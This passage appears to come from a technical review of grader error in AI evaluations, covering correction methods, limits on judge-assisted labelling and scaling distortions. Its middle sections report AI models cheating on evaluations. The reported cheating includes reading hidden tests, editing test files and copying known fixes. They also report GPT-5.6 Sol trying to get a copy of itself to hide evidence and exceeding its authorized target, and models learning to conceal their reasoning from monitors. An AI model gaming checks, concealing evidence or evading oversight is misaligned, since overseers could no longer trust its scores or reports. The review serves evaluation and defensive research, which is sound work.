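Fiedler tested these methods on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge saw each model's reasoning but not its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions for the audit and the rest for the test. For shared calibration, Fiedler used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new competitor.

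In biology, as described earlier, Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma.

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
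| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but the corrected scores put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The raw difference already had the wrong sign, and shared calibration made the error much larger. When Gemma 4 31B was the judge instead, the raw difference was −11.5 points and shared calibration changed it to −21.8.

Even Qwen's corrected score, which used Qwen's own labels, was 14 points too low. At the error rates measured in the audit, a model with 71.8% accuracy should have had a raw score of about 88%, but Qwen's raw score on the test questions was 82.6%. The correction divided this shortfall of about 5 points by a J of 0.38, which produced the 14-point error.

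PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead, and the interval did not contain the true value. Doubling the number of labels gave a similar result (+14.2). The error may be partly due to an unlucky split, since every result used the same division into audit and test questions.

The reference labels may also explain some of the judge's apparent errors. The judge graded the reasoning, while the labels recorded whether the final answer was right. If the judge correctly failed a response for incomplete reasoning but the final answer was right, that would count as a false fail.

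Shared calibration also failed in mathematics, where the warning signs were weaker. The two models were almost tied, at 73.8% for Gemma and 73.5% for Qwen, and chance could explain the difference in J. Yet with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6). Fiedler gives a formula for the error in the corrected score of the model without labels:

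error = [t × difference in sensitivity − (1 − t) × difference in specificity] / J

Here t is Gemma's true rate, J is the value for Qwen, and each difference is Gemma's value minus Qwen's. Both differences were −0.060, which gives an error of (−0.044 + 0.016)/0.516, or about −5 points. Gemma's corrected score was 7 points too low, so the mismatch accounts for most of the error. With PPI++, Gemma was an estimated 0.9 points behind Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero.

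In law, with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw score was ahead by 2.5 points, almost exactly its true lead of 2.6. But Gemma's raw score was 72.3% against a true rate of 33.4%, and the other model's was 69.8% against 30.8%. Both scores were about 39 points too high, so the errors canceled when one was subtracted from the other. An accurate gap on one comparison is therefore little evidence that the judge is accurate.

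### The "twice the data" limit

PPI++ gets more information from the same labels, but the gain is limited. Dorner and colleagues, in a paper subtitled "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data", show that even unlimited judge verdicts can at most double the value of the labels. This limit holds when the judge agrees with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. An evaluator with 200 labels and such a judge can do no better than one with 400 labels and no judge.

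The proof first shows that no unbiased method can beat PPI++ with the best λ, given a random sample of labels and any number of extra verdicts. It then shows that each label used with PPI++ is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and true success. The verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variation in success, and only human labels can reduce the uncertainty from the rest.

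The second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half under the stated condition. Dorner and colleagues express ρ² in terms of the judge's agreement rate, its specificity, and the difference between the agreement rate and the model's success rate, then check every combination that could give a maximum.

An example shows why the limit is two. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and the judge makes 10 errors. In the best case, the judge catches all 10 failures but also rejects 10 successes. Its 80 passes are then all correct and add no variance, but only half of its 20 fails are real. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge, so each label used with the judge is worth 1.8 labels without it. If the model fails once and the judge errs once in 100 tasks, the value rises to 1.98.

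In experiments on MMLU, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons judged by GPT-4, it always stayed below two. The gain can be slightly larger if the judge reports its confidence. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain to just above two when evaluating Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 points less accurate than the judge.

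A judge that is more accurate than the model it grades doesn't guarantee a large gain. If the model succeeds half the time, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 agrees with the reference on 80% of attempts. That is well above the model's 50% success rate, but each reference label combined with the judge's grades is still worth only 1.6 labels used without the judge.

### Judges that use tools

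The condition compares the judge's errors with the model's failures, so it may not hold when checking work is much easier than doing it. Giving the judge tools can often make checking easier. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that read a fixed set of material from those that reach a verdict by running explicit checks, such as inspecting a file.

Dorner and colleagues also prove a looser limit for better judges. If the model succeeds at least half the time and the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the model has failures, each label used with the judge is worth at most 2/ε labels used without it. If the judge makes a quarter as many errors as the model has failures, the limit is eight labels.

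Two audits described earlier suggest how much each label can be worth. On MiniWeb, the judge model's estimated error rates imply that each label was worth about 3.5 labels, although those rates are uncertain. In the data-analysis study, where the grader had the correct answers, it made two errors while the agent failed 81 tasks, so each label was worth about 20.

The limit can return as models improve, even if the judge stays equally good. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, which leaves about four failures in 642 tasks. If those scores are correct, a judge would have to make fewer than four errors on the whole benchmark to avoid the original limit. A tool-using judge might make that few errors by checking the outcome directly, but confirming this would require many labels.

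Different ways of sampling may help a little. A judge that is weaker than the model overall can still be stronger on some subjects, so the gain on those subjects could exceed a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues checked the 57 MMLU subjects separately and found that this happened in none of them when GPT-4 judged stronger models, and in six when Claude judged the weaker GPT-4.

The limit also assumes that the evaluator learns about the judge only from labels on the model under evaluation. Reusing the judge's error rates from another model can further reduce the number of new labels needed, but it brings back the risk that ruined the biology comparison.

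### What to report

A reader should be able to redo the correction from the published figures. The table gives an example for the invented model that succeeds half the time.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 60% of 1,000 attempts |
| Corrected rate and method | 50%, by PPI++ |
| 95% interval | 44% to 56%, including chance variation in both the test attempts and the audit |
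| Sensitivity | 90% (90 of 100 successes) |
| Specificity | 70% (70 of 100 failures) |
| Source of the labels | Two engineers labeled 200 randomly chosen attempts by this model without seeing the verdicts, and a third settled disagreements |

A comparison should report all of these figures for each model, along with the corrected gap and its interval. Fiedler also recommends reporting the difference in J between the models, with an interval, and whether the models shared an audit sample. Shared calibration is hard to defend if the interval for the difference in J excludes zero, and it may still be unsafe otherwise, as the mathematics results show.

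Both models should attempt the same tasks. To calculate the interval for the gap between their pass rates, the evaluator can repeatedly resample the tasks, keeping the two models' results on each task together, and resample the audit separately. The range of the resulting gaps then reflects uncertainty from both the tasks and the audit.

Evaluators should choose the correction method before seeing which model it favors. If they have labels for a random sample of each model's attempts, PPI++ is the best default. If they have labels for only one model, they should report the Rogan–Gladen result as conditional on the grader having the same error rates for both models, and they should label some of the other model's attempts before claiming that either one is ahead.

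## Scoring attempts in which the model exploited the evaluation

Correcting one model's score with error rates measured on another assumes the grader detects both models' failures equally well. That assumption is false when a model finds a flaw in the evaluation and uses it to pass. METR calls this cheating, which it defines to cover exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies the task forbids. An exploit run is an attempt that gains its score in either way.

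NIST, the US standards institute, uses a broader definition, based on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. It says that for measurement, it doesn't matter whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the evaluator expected. If the instructions don't forbid looking up a published answer, an agent that does so breaks no rule, but its pass doesn't show that it could have worked out the answer.

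### Why the error rate depends on the model

A weak test passes an unintentional error only when the test doesn't check for it. Passing through an exploit also depends on whether the model finds a flaw and uses it, so the same grader can be accurate for one model and unreliable for another. Suppose two models can each solve 50 of 100 tasks. The first fails the other 50 and scores 50%. The second exploits a flaw to pass 15 of the other 50 and scores 65%. The grader's specificity is 100% for the first model and 70% for the second, and the first model ranks lower because it didn't exploit the flaw.

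Models differ in how often they exploit evaluations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks, with every attempt audited. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of attempts on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The grader therefore passed about 21% of the attempts without a legitimate solution (15.4 of 73.9 percentage points). Cheating inflated some models' scores up to fivefold.

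More capable models can find more complicated exploits, but they don't always use them more often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviewed the evidence and found it mixed. In two studies, more capable models generally cheated more, although this didn't hold for OpenAI's GPT models in one study or Anthropic's Claude models in the other. In a third study, more capable models cheated less.

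### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In some runs, for example, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

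| Exploit runs counted as | Time horizon | 95% interval | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How well does the model do if only work within the rules counts? |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does it do in the runs where it didn't cheat? |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | How well does it do if any way of passing counts? |

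Most readers want to know how well the model would do if it couldn't cheat, and counting exploit runs as either failures or successes doesn't quite measure that. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, a model passes 40 honestly, fails 30 and passes 30 by cheating. Its pass rate is 40% if the exploit runs count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. If the model couldn't have cheated, it would have scored somewhere between the two, because some of the 30 exploit runs might have succeeded honestly.

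Discarding the exploit runs gives 40/70, or 57%. That is accurate only if the model would also have succeeded honestly in 57% of the exploit runs. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the figure is too high. If it cheats because a shortcut is quicker, counting those runs as failures can be too harsh. On SWE-Bench Pro, as described earlier, a model that had copied the original fix on 351 tasks solved 237 of them after the researchers blocked access to GitHub, so counting all 351 as failures or all as successes would have misstated its ability.

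Discarding runs also makes a time horizon harder to estimate. The suite that METR (2026) revised in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. A strong model passes most of the short tasks, so the long ones largely determine where its success rate falls to 50%. If the model cheats in every run at a long task, discarding those runs removes the task from the calculation. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way. The resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

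METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its published guidance is that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which rules out two of them. The third, 11.3 hours, has an interval that extends to 40 hours and depends on METR having identified the exploit runs correctly. None of the intervals includes the largest source of uncertainty, which is how to count those runs. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

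According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks in November. These should extend the range it can measure, but long tasks can also contain flaws.

### GPT-5.4 and the share of cheating on long tasks

The scoring rule had a smaller effect on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, but still enough to change its rank. Smith's AI-generated news report, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives a time horizon of about 5.7 hours if exploit runs count as failures and 13 hours if they count as successes. Claude Opus 4.6 had about 12 hours under the stricter rule, but comparing that with GPT-5.4's 13 would be unfair because only GPT-5.4 would get credit for cheating. Opus 4.6 cheats too; according to Rogero, METR found that it tried to in about 80% of attempts on an early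 version of another benchmark, MirrorCode.

METR also looked at long tasks across several companies' models. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls its figure a minimum because reviewers may have missed some cases.

Even if a model cheats equally often at every task length, cheating will account for a larger share of its passes on long tasks, which are harder to complete honestly. Suppose it cheats successfully in 5 of every 100 attempts. On short tasks, where it also succeeds honestly 90 times, cheating accounts for 5 of 95 passes, or 5%. On long tasks, where it succeeds honestly only 10 times, cheating accounts for 5 of 15, or 33%. An evaluator with limited time should therefore review passes on the hardest tasks first.

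### How METR reviews suspicious runs

METR runs the model six times on each task. Language models and keyword searches then flag runs that may involve cheating, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide which to rescore before METR calculates the time horizon. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

This review can miss an exploit run, which then still counts as a success, or mistake an unusual but legitimate solution for cheating and count it as a failure. In the invented example, suppose the review catches 80% of the 30 exploit runs and wrongly rejects 5% of the 40 honest passes. That would leave 6 exploit runs and 38 honest passes, for a score of 44% instead of the true score of 40%. As with any audit of suspicious cases, people should also read a random sample of the unflagged passes.

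*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared human review with three other ways to detect cheating: a judge model, extra hidden tests and a check for edited test files. The judge model was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, while the hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) argues that both human inspection and judge models can be unreliable. It instead plants known flaws in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This gives reliable labels for the planted flaws, but an agent may find others.

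### How instructions affect cheating

METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Rogero reproduces results from a test METR published in 2025, in which the model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%. Two other additions lowered it to 70%. If METR ran each prompt 20 times, chance could explain these differences.

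Kouremetis provides much stronger evidence that instructions affect how often models cheat. A prompt that listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the evaluation's software.

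Evaluators should state clearly which methods are forbidden and publish the prompt along with the cheating rate. They should also fix the flaw that allows cheating, even if they use a stricter prompt, because different models will respond differently to that prompt.

### Separating the grader from the agent

Many coding benchmarks run their tests in an environment that the agent's code can change. That code can interfere with the tests or falsify their results even after the agent has stopped working. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, describe a system called SplitBench that separates the work, the tests and the verdict:

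1. The agent works in its own environment, which contains neither the hidden tests nor the expected answers.
2. When it stops, SplitBench copies the permitted files into a fresh environment and runs the code there on the test inputs.
3. A grader outside that environment compares the outputs with the expected answers and gives the verdict.

In one task, for example, the agent must extend a small programming language to support selecting every second character of a text. The test environment receives the input "abcdef", and only the separate grader has the expected answer, "ace". A false message that the test passed has no effect, because the grader checks only the output.

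Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer software projects, at a median cost of about $10 per task. To check that the conversion had not changed what the tasks measured, they had two models attempt them and graded the same files with both the original grader and SplitBench. The two agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 attempts, or 98.7%. The 18 disagreements had three causes:

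- In 12, the agent had edited the benchmark's tests to match its solution or written extra ones that failed to compile. The original grader used the agent's test files, while SplitBench used the benchmark's.
- In 5, all on one task, the tests crashed and the original grader counted them as passed.
- In 1, the program's result depended on timing, so the same files could pass on one run and fail on the next.

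None of these was an error by SplitBench, but the 98.7% excludes seven attempts that SplitBench wrongly left ungraded because of the file types they contained. Counting those as disagreements lowers the figure to 98.2%. The 12 cases with changed test files also show an advantage of separation. Developers often edit tests for legitimate reasons, and separation lets SplitBench grade the work without anyone having to decide whether the agent meant to cheat.

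High agreement on ordinary attempts is weak evidence of security, so Houlamy and colleagues also told Claude Opus 5.5 to try to pass the converted tasks without solving them. The model's own safeguards stopped some attempts. Of the 307 it completed, 64 (21%) passed. Of these, 47 exploited weak tests from the original benchmarks, 12 used answers that were already public, and two exploited errors in converting the tasks. In the other three, the code produced the expected results without the feature the task asked for. None exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself.

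A smaller trial against the original graders had a far higher success rate, with 71 of 96 completed attempts passing. The comparison is rough because safeguards had stopped nearly three quarters of the attempts in that trial. When SplitBench regraded the 71 passing attempts, it rejected 55.

Separation therefore protects the verdict from tampering, but the tests still have to be good. Separation also doesn't suit every task. SplitBench can't grade tasks that require a running service or have a speed target, and most of the converted DeepSWE tasks still rely on the original software's report of whether existing features work.

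### How common exploitation is now

Several studies from 2026 found high rates of cheating. Under the ordinary prompt in the study by Kouremetis, 37.1% of passes on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench involved cheating. One earlier audit of Cybench had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs, and another in 3.4% of successful attempts. Rogero cites an audit by the software company Cursor in which a judge model classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro as having retrieved a known solution.

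Agents may also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The rate was 94% among agents who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, and 34% among those who saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. If agents in an evaluation can see each other's work, one exploit can affect many attempts, so the evaluator can't treat those attempts as independent.

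More recent results show much lower rates for some models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan released a test covering 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from those two companies. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. Some newer models from other companies still had higher rates than the leaders. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both from November.

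OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar improvement between two of the company's models. On a test of difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence of a change on that test, but OpenAI designed the test after a specific security incident, and it covers only one kind of misconduct.

These studies measure different things. Gray Swan counts cheating as a share of all runs on ordinary tasks, while Kouremetis's 37.1% is a share of passes on cybersecurity problems. Thaman found that some models that don't cheat on standard tasks cheat on harder versions. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models probably cheat less than their predecessors in many situations, but an evaluator can't assume that GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate would hold on METR's long tasks.

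### How to read a low detected rate

Apart from false alarms, the detected rate equals the true rate multiplied by the share of exploit runs that the review catches. A detected rate of 1% could mean that the model cheats in 1% of runs and the review catches them all, or that the model cheats in 10% and the review catches a tenth of them.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and it often reasoned about the evaluation. Rogero adds that penalizing a model in training for what its written reasoning reveals can teach it to hide that reasoning and still cheat.

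A low rate of detected cheating is more convincing if the review also catches subtle exploits planted as a test, and if people find no cheating in a random sample of unflagged passes. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if reviewers find no cheating in 100 unflagged passes, the true share could still be as high as about 3%. They should sample the hardest tasks separately, since cheating could be much more common there.

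### A rule for scoring and rerunning

If a score is meant to measure ability within the rules, confirmed exploit runs should count as failures. Evaluators should then fix the flaw, check that a legitimate solution still passes, and rerun the affected tasks for every model in the comparison. A model that did not exploit the flaw the first time might do so on another run.

After closing the flaw, the evaluator should rerun all of a model's attempts at an affected task, not only those that exploited it. Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 attempts succeeded legitimately and 30 exploited the flaw, and that the model succeeds 45% of the time once the flaw is closed. If the evaluator reruns only the 30 exploit runs, about 13 or 14 will succeed, which brings the total success rate to about 54%. This is too high because the model got a second chance only at attempts where it had exploited the flaw.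 Rerunning all 100 gives the correct 45%, apart from chance variation.

Until the rerun is complete, the evaluator should report all three totals for each model, along with the number of exploit runs, the prompt and the method of detection. The invented model's totals would be 40% with exploit runs counted as failures, 57% with them discarded and 70% with them counted as successes. If another model scores 30% with no exploit runs, it ranks lower under all three rules. If it scores 50%, it ranks higher only when exploit runs count as failures, so the evaluator should not rank the two models before the rerun.

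## How grader error changes scaling and capability results

Capability and scaling studies report levels (such as a 40% success rate), trends (how that rate changes over time or with more computing power) and rankings of models. A grading error can make one of these wrong without affecting another. For example, a grader that is equally lenient with every model makes all the levels too high but still ranks the models correctly.

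### Differences that shrink and trends that aren't real

A grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity gives a score of 42% to a model that truly succeeds 20% of the time, and 54% to one that succeeds 40% of the time. The second model succeeds twice as often, but its score is only 29% higher. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12 because, when the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0.6 here.

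A different kind of grader error would preserve the doubling. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), rule-based graders for mathematics almost never pass a wrong answer, but on average they pass only 86% to 93% of correct ones. If a grader passes 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones, the two models score 18% and 36%, which are both too low but still show the doubling.

Grading error can also create a trend. The table shows two pairs of models with identical scores.

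| | True success rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real progress, older model | 20% | 90% | 70% | 42% |
| Real progress, newer model | 40% | 90% | 70% | 54% |
| No progress, older model | 40% | 90% | 90% | 42% |
| No progress, newer model | 40% | 90% | 70% | 54% |

Only reference labels for both the older and the newer model would reveal which pair an evaluator is looking at.

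Specificity can fall because newer models make more convincing mistakes, or because the evaluator has switched to another judge model. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge in one grading system made no clear difference to the system's F1 score. But in each run through one benchmark, the system wrongly accepted about 92 fewer criteria and wrongly rejected 155 more. An evaluator who made this switch between two model releases could wrongly conclude that the newer model was weaker, when the judge had become stricter.

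When an older and a newer model are graded by different judges, the gap between their scores may partly reflect the change of judge. Regrading the older model's saved attempts with the new judge removes this problem, but the comparison can still favor the newer model if its mistakes are harder to spot.

### When success is rare

A grader that is right 95% of the time can still be wrong about most of the attempts it passes. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of 1,000 attempts, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. The grader passes 19 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. Only 19 of the 68 passes, or 28%, are real, and the score of 6.8% is more than three times the true rate. For 90% of the passes to be real, the specificity would have to be about 99.8%.

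This matters most for claims that a model can do something no earlier model could. When passes are rare, checking them all takes little work. In this example, reading all 68 would remove every false pass if the reader made no mistakes.

Some graders are especially bad at recognizing failures. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models that checked answers to questions about medical images. After statistical adjustment, the odds of a grading error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Such a grader looks accurate when the model it grades usually succeeds, but it does badly when that model usually fails.

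Grader error also distorts scaling curves when success is rare. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute doubles a model's true success rate, and the same 95% grader scores every version.

| Computing | True success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1% | 5.9% |
| 10× | 2% | 6.8% |
| 100× | 4% | 8.6% |
| 1,000× | 8% | 12.2% |
| 10,000× | 16% | 19.4% |

The true rate grows steadily, but the score barely moves at first and then seems to rise sharply. The score grows by a factor of 1.26 from the second row to the third. Extending that growth would predict a final score of about 14%, but the model would get 19.4%.

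### Why more attempts can't remove false passes

Many scaling studies give a model more attempts at each task instead of more training. They often report coverage, which is pass@k averaged over all tasks. If a grader wrongly passes 2% of attempts, it has about an 87% chance of passing at least one of 100 independent attempts at a task the model can never solve.

In practice, someone has to choose one of the attempts to use, and a common rule is to submit the first one that passes. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, s the grader's sensitivity and f its false-pass rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. Each attempt can end in three ways:

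- a correct pass, with probability a = p × s
- a false pass, with probability b = (1 − p) × f
- a fail, with probability 1 − a − b

After a fail, the next attempt has the same three probabilities. So whichever attempt passes first, it is correct with probability a/(a + b). Allowing N attempts only makes it more likely that one of them passes:

chance of submitting correct work = a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^N]

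As the number of attempts N grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the result rises toward a/(a + b) but never exceeds it.

For example, suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct attempts (s) and 2% of incorrect ones (f), and the model submits the first attempt the grader accepts. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts at a task, each attempt has a 9% chance of being correct and accepted (a) and a 1.8% chance of being incorrect and accepted (b). The chance of submitting correct work is 9% with one attempt and 57% with ten, and it can never exceed 83%, however many attempts are allowed. On a harder task where the model succeeds in only 1% of attempts, the limit is 31%.

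If the grader has no false passes, b is zero and the limit is 100%, however many correct attempts the grader rejects. False fails then only increase the number of attempts needed. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) makes the same distinction after finding 28 faults in the grading of a coding benchmark. Of these, 24 caused false fails and only 2 caused false passes, but those 2 could limit what resampling achieves.

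False passes do little harm when they are rare and each task gets only a few attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that they reduce the share of tasks with correct submissions by at most the average false-pass rate times the number of attempts. With a false-pass rate of 0.1% and ten attempts, the loss is at most one percentage point. With 1,000 attempts, the limit reaches 100 percentage points and no longer guarantees anything.

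### When the errors fall on the same tasks

The 87% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of a false pass. But false passes often come from a fault in one task's tests or answer key, which makes them recur on that task. *Checking the Checkers* describes a mathematics grader that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. It would make that mistake every time, but only on those questions.

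Suppose a model can solve none of 100 tasks, and the grader wrongly passes 2% of its attempts overall. The errors could follow either of two patterns:

| | Score with 1 attempt | Coverage with 10 attempts | Coverage with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% false passes on every task | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 50% false passes on 4 tasks, none on the rest | 2% | 4% | 4% |

An overall error rate therefore doesn't show how much false passes will inflate coverage. The evaluator also needs to know how the errors are distributed across tasks, which means auditing a sample of tasks, with several attempts at each.

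False fails distort coverage more when they are concentrated on a few tasks. If a grader rejects one correct attempt in ten at random, trying again usually solves the problem, but if it rejects every attempt on one task in ten, coverage can't exceed 90%. *VerifierBench* (2026) found such concentrated errors in checking programs written by language models. In one set of tests, roughly a third of the 222 programs rejected every attempt at their task, good or bad, and these programs produced at least 93% of all false fails. Running each program on one known good solution would have exposed them.

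Grading the same attempt again doesn't help much, because repeated verdicts on one attempt are not independent, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out.

### Two studies of repeated attempts at coding tasks

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Language Monkeys* how much repeated attempts can raise a score. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, up to 250 independent attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite. Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

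They calculated coverage at smaller numbers of attempts from the full set of verdicts. If C of the N attempts at a problem pass, the chance that k randomly chosen attempts include at least one pass is

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k attempts from the N − C fails) / (ways to choose k attempts from all N)

Coverage is the average over all problems. The formula counts every pass as a success, so the 56% includes any problem with even one false pass in 250 attempts. Yu, Zhu and colleagues later overturned 176 passes by other agents on the same benchmark, which suggests that some of the gain was not real.

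Brown and colleagues examined their graders and found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results when rerun on the same code. For example, some patches left the items of an unordered set in no fixed order and passed only when the items happened to be in the order the test required. Removing these problems gave similar results, but it didn't address tests that always accept a wrong patch. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests rejected at least one known correct solution on 35 of 122 problems.

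Llama 3 70B "solved" all but one of 128 GSM8K problems at least once when given 10,000 attempts at each, and the answer key for the remaining problem was wrong. That error alone kept the model from full coverage.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, tested the accuracy limit directly on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each set has basic tests, which served as the grader, and extended tests, which provided the reference labels. Most models made at least 200 attempts at each HumanEval task and 50 at each MBPP task.

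The weaker a model was, the smaller the share of its passes that were correct. For several models, this share was below GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate, so those models could never match GPT-4o by resampling. This doesn't prove that weak models make more deceptive mistakes, because even if every model had the same false-pass rate, a larger share of the passes would be false for a model that succeeds less often, as in the example of rare success. The effect was strongest on tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analyzed, fewer than 90% of the passes were correct.

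Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple model of this process. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they classed 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The basic tests accepted all correct programs and 25% of incorrect ones. Applying the formula above to each group gives these results:

| Attempts allowed | Correct program submitted | Wrong program submitted | Nothing submitted | Correct minus wrong |
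|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 44.9 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 47.2 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 46.1 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 43.4 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 43.2 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is two, even if attempts are free. In the actual data, if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number is five or fewer for all four models tested.

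Programs that first pass on a later attempt are also more likely to be wrong. In this model, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% of those that first pass on the second attempt and 58% on the third. The share rises because most of the tasks still unsolved by then are hard ones, not because the grader has changed.

### Correct answers with bad reasoning

Grading with an answer key doesn't assess a model's reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning as false passes. That definition is right for claims that a model can reason through a problem, but not for claims only that it gets the right answer. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B answered a competition problem with a list of headings such as "Derive a formula", did none of the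 calculations, and still gave the correct answer.

People read the solutions step by step, with up to 256 attempts per problem. Accuracy generally rose with more attempts under both automatic and human grading, but the gap between the two remained. The gap was larger for coverage than when a separate model picked the best attempt, and it grew with problem difficulty.

These were older models without long reasoning, but Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer one, Qwen3-8B. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, they had it make up to eight attempts at each problem and grouped the problems by how soon an attempt passed. Three people with mathematics PhDs then checked 100 randomly chosen passing attempts from each group, without knowing which group each came from.

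| First pass came within | False passes, by human check | False passes, by the stricter of two judge models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 attempts | 28% | 12% |
| 3–4 attempts | 35% | 18% |
| 5–8 attempts | 49% | 24% |

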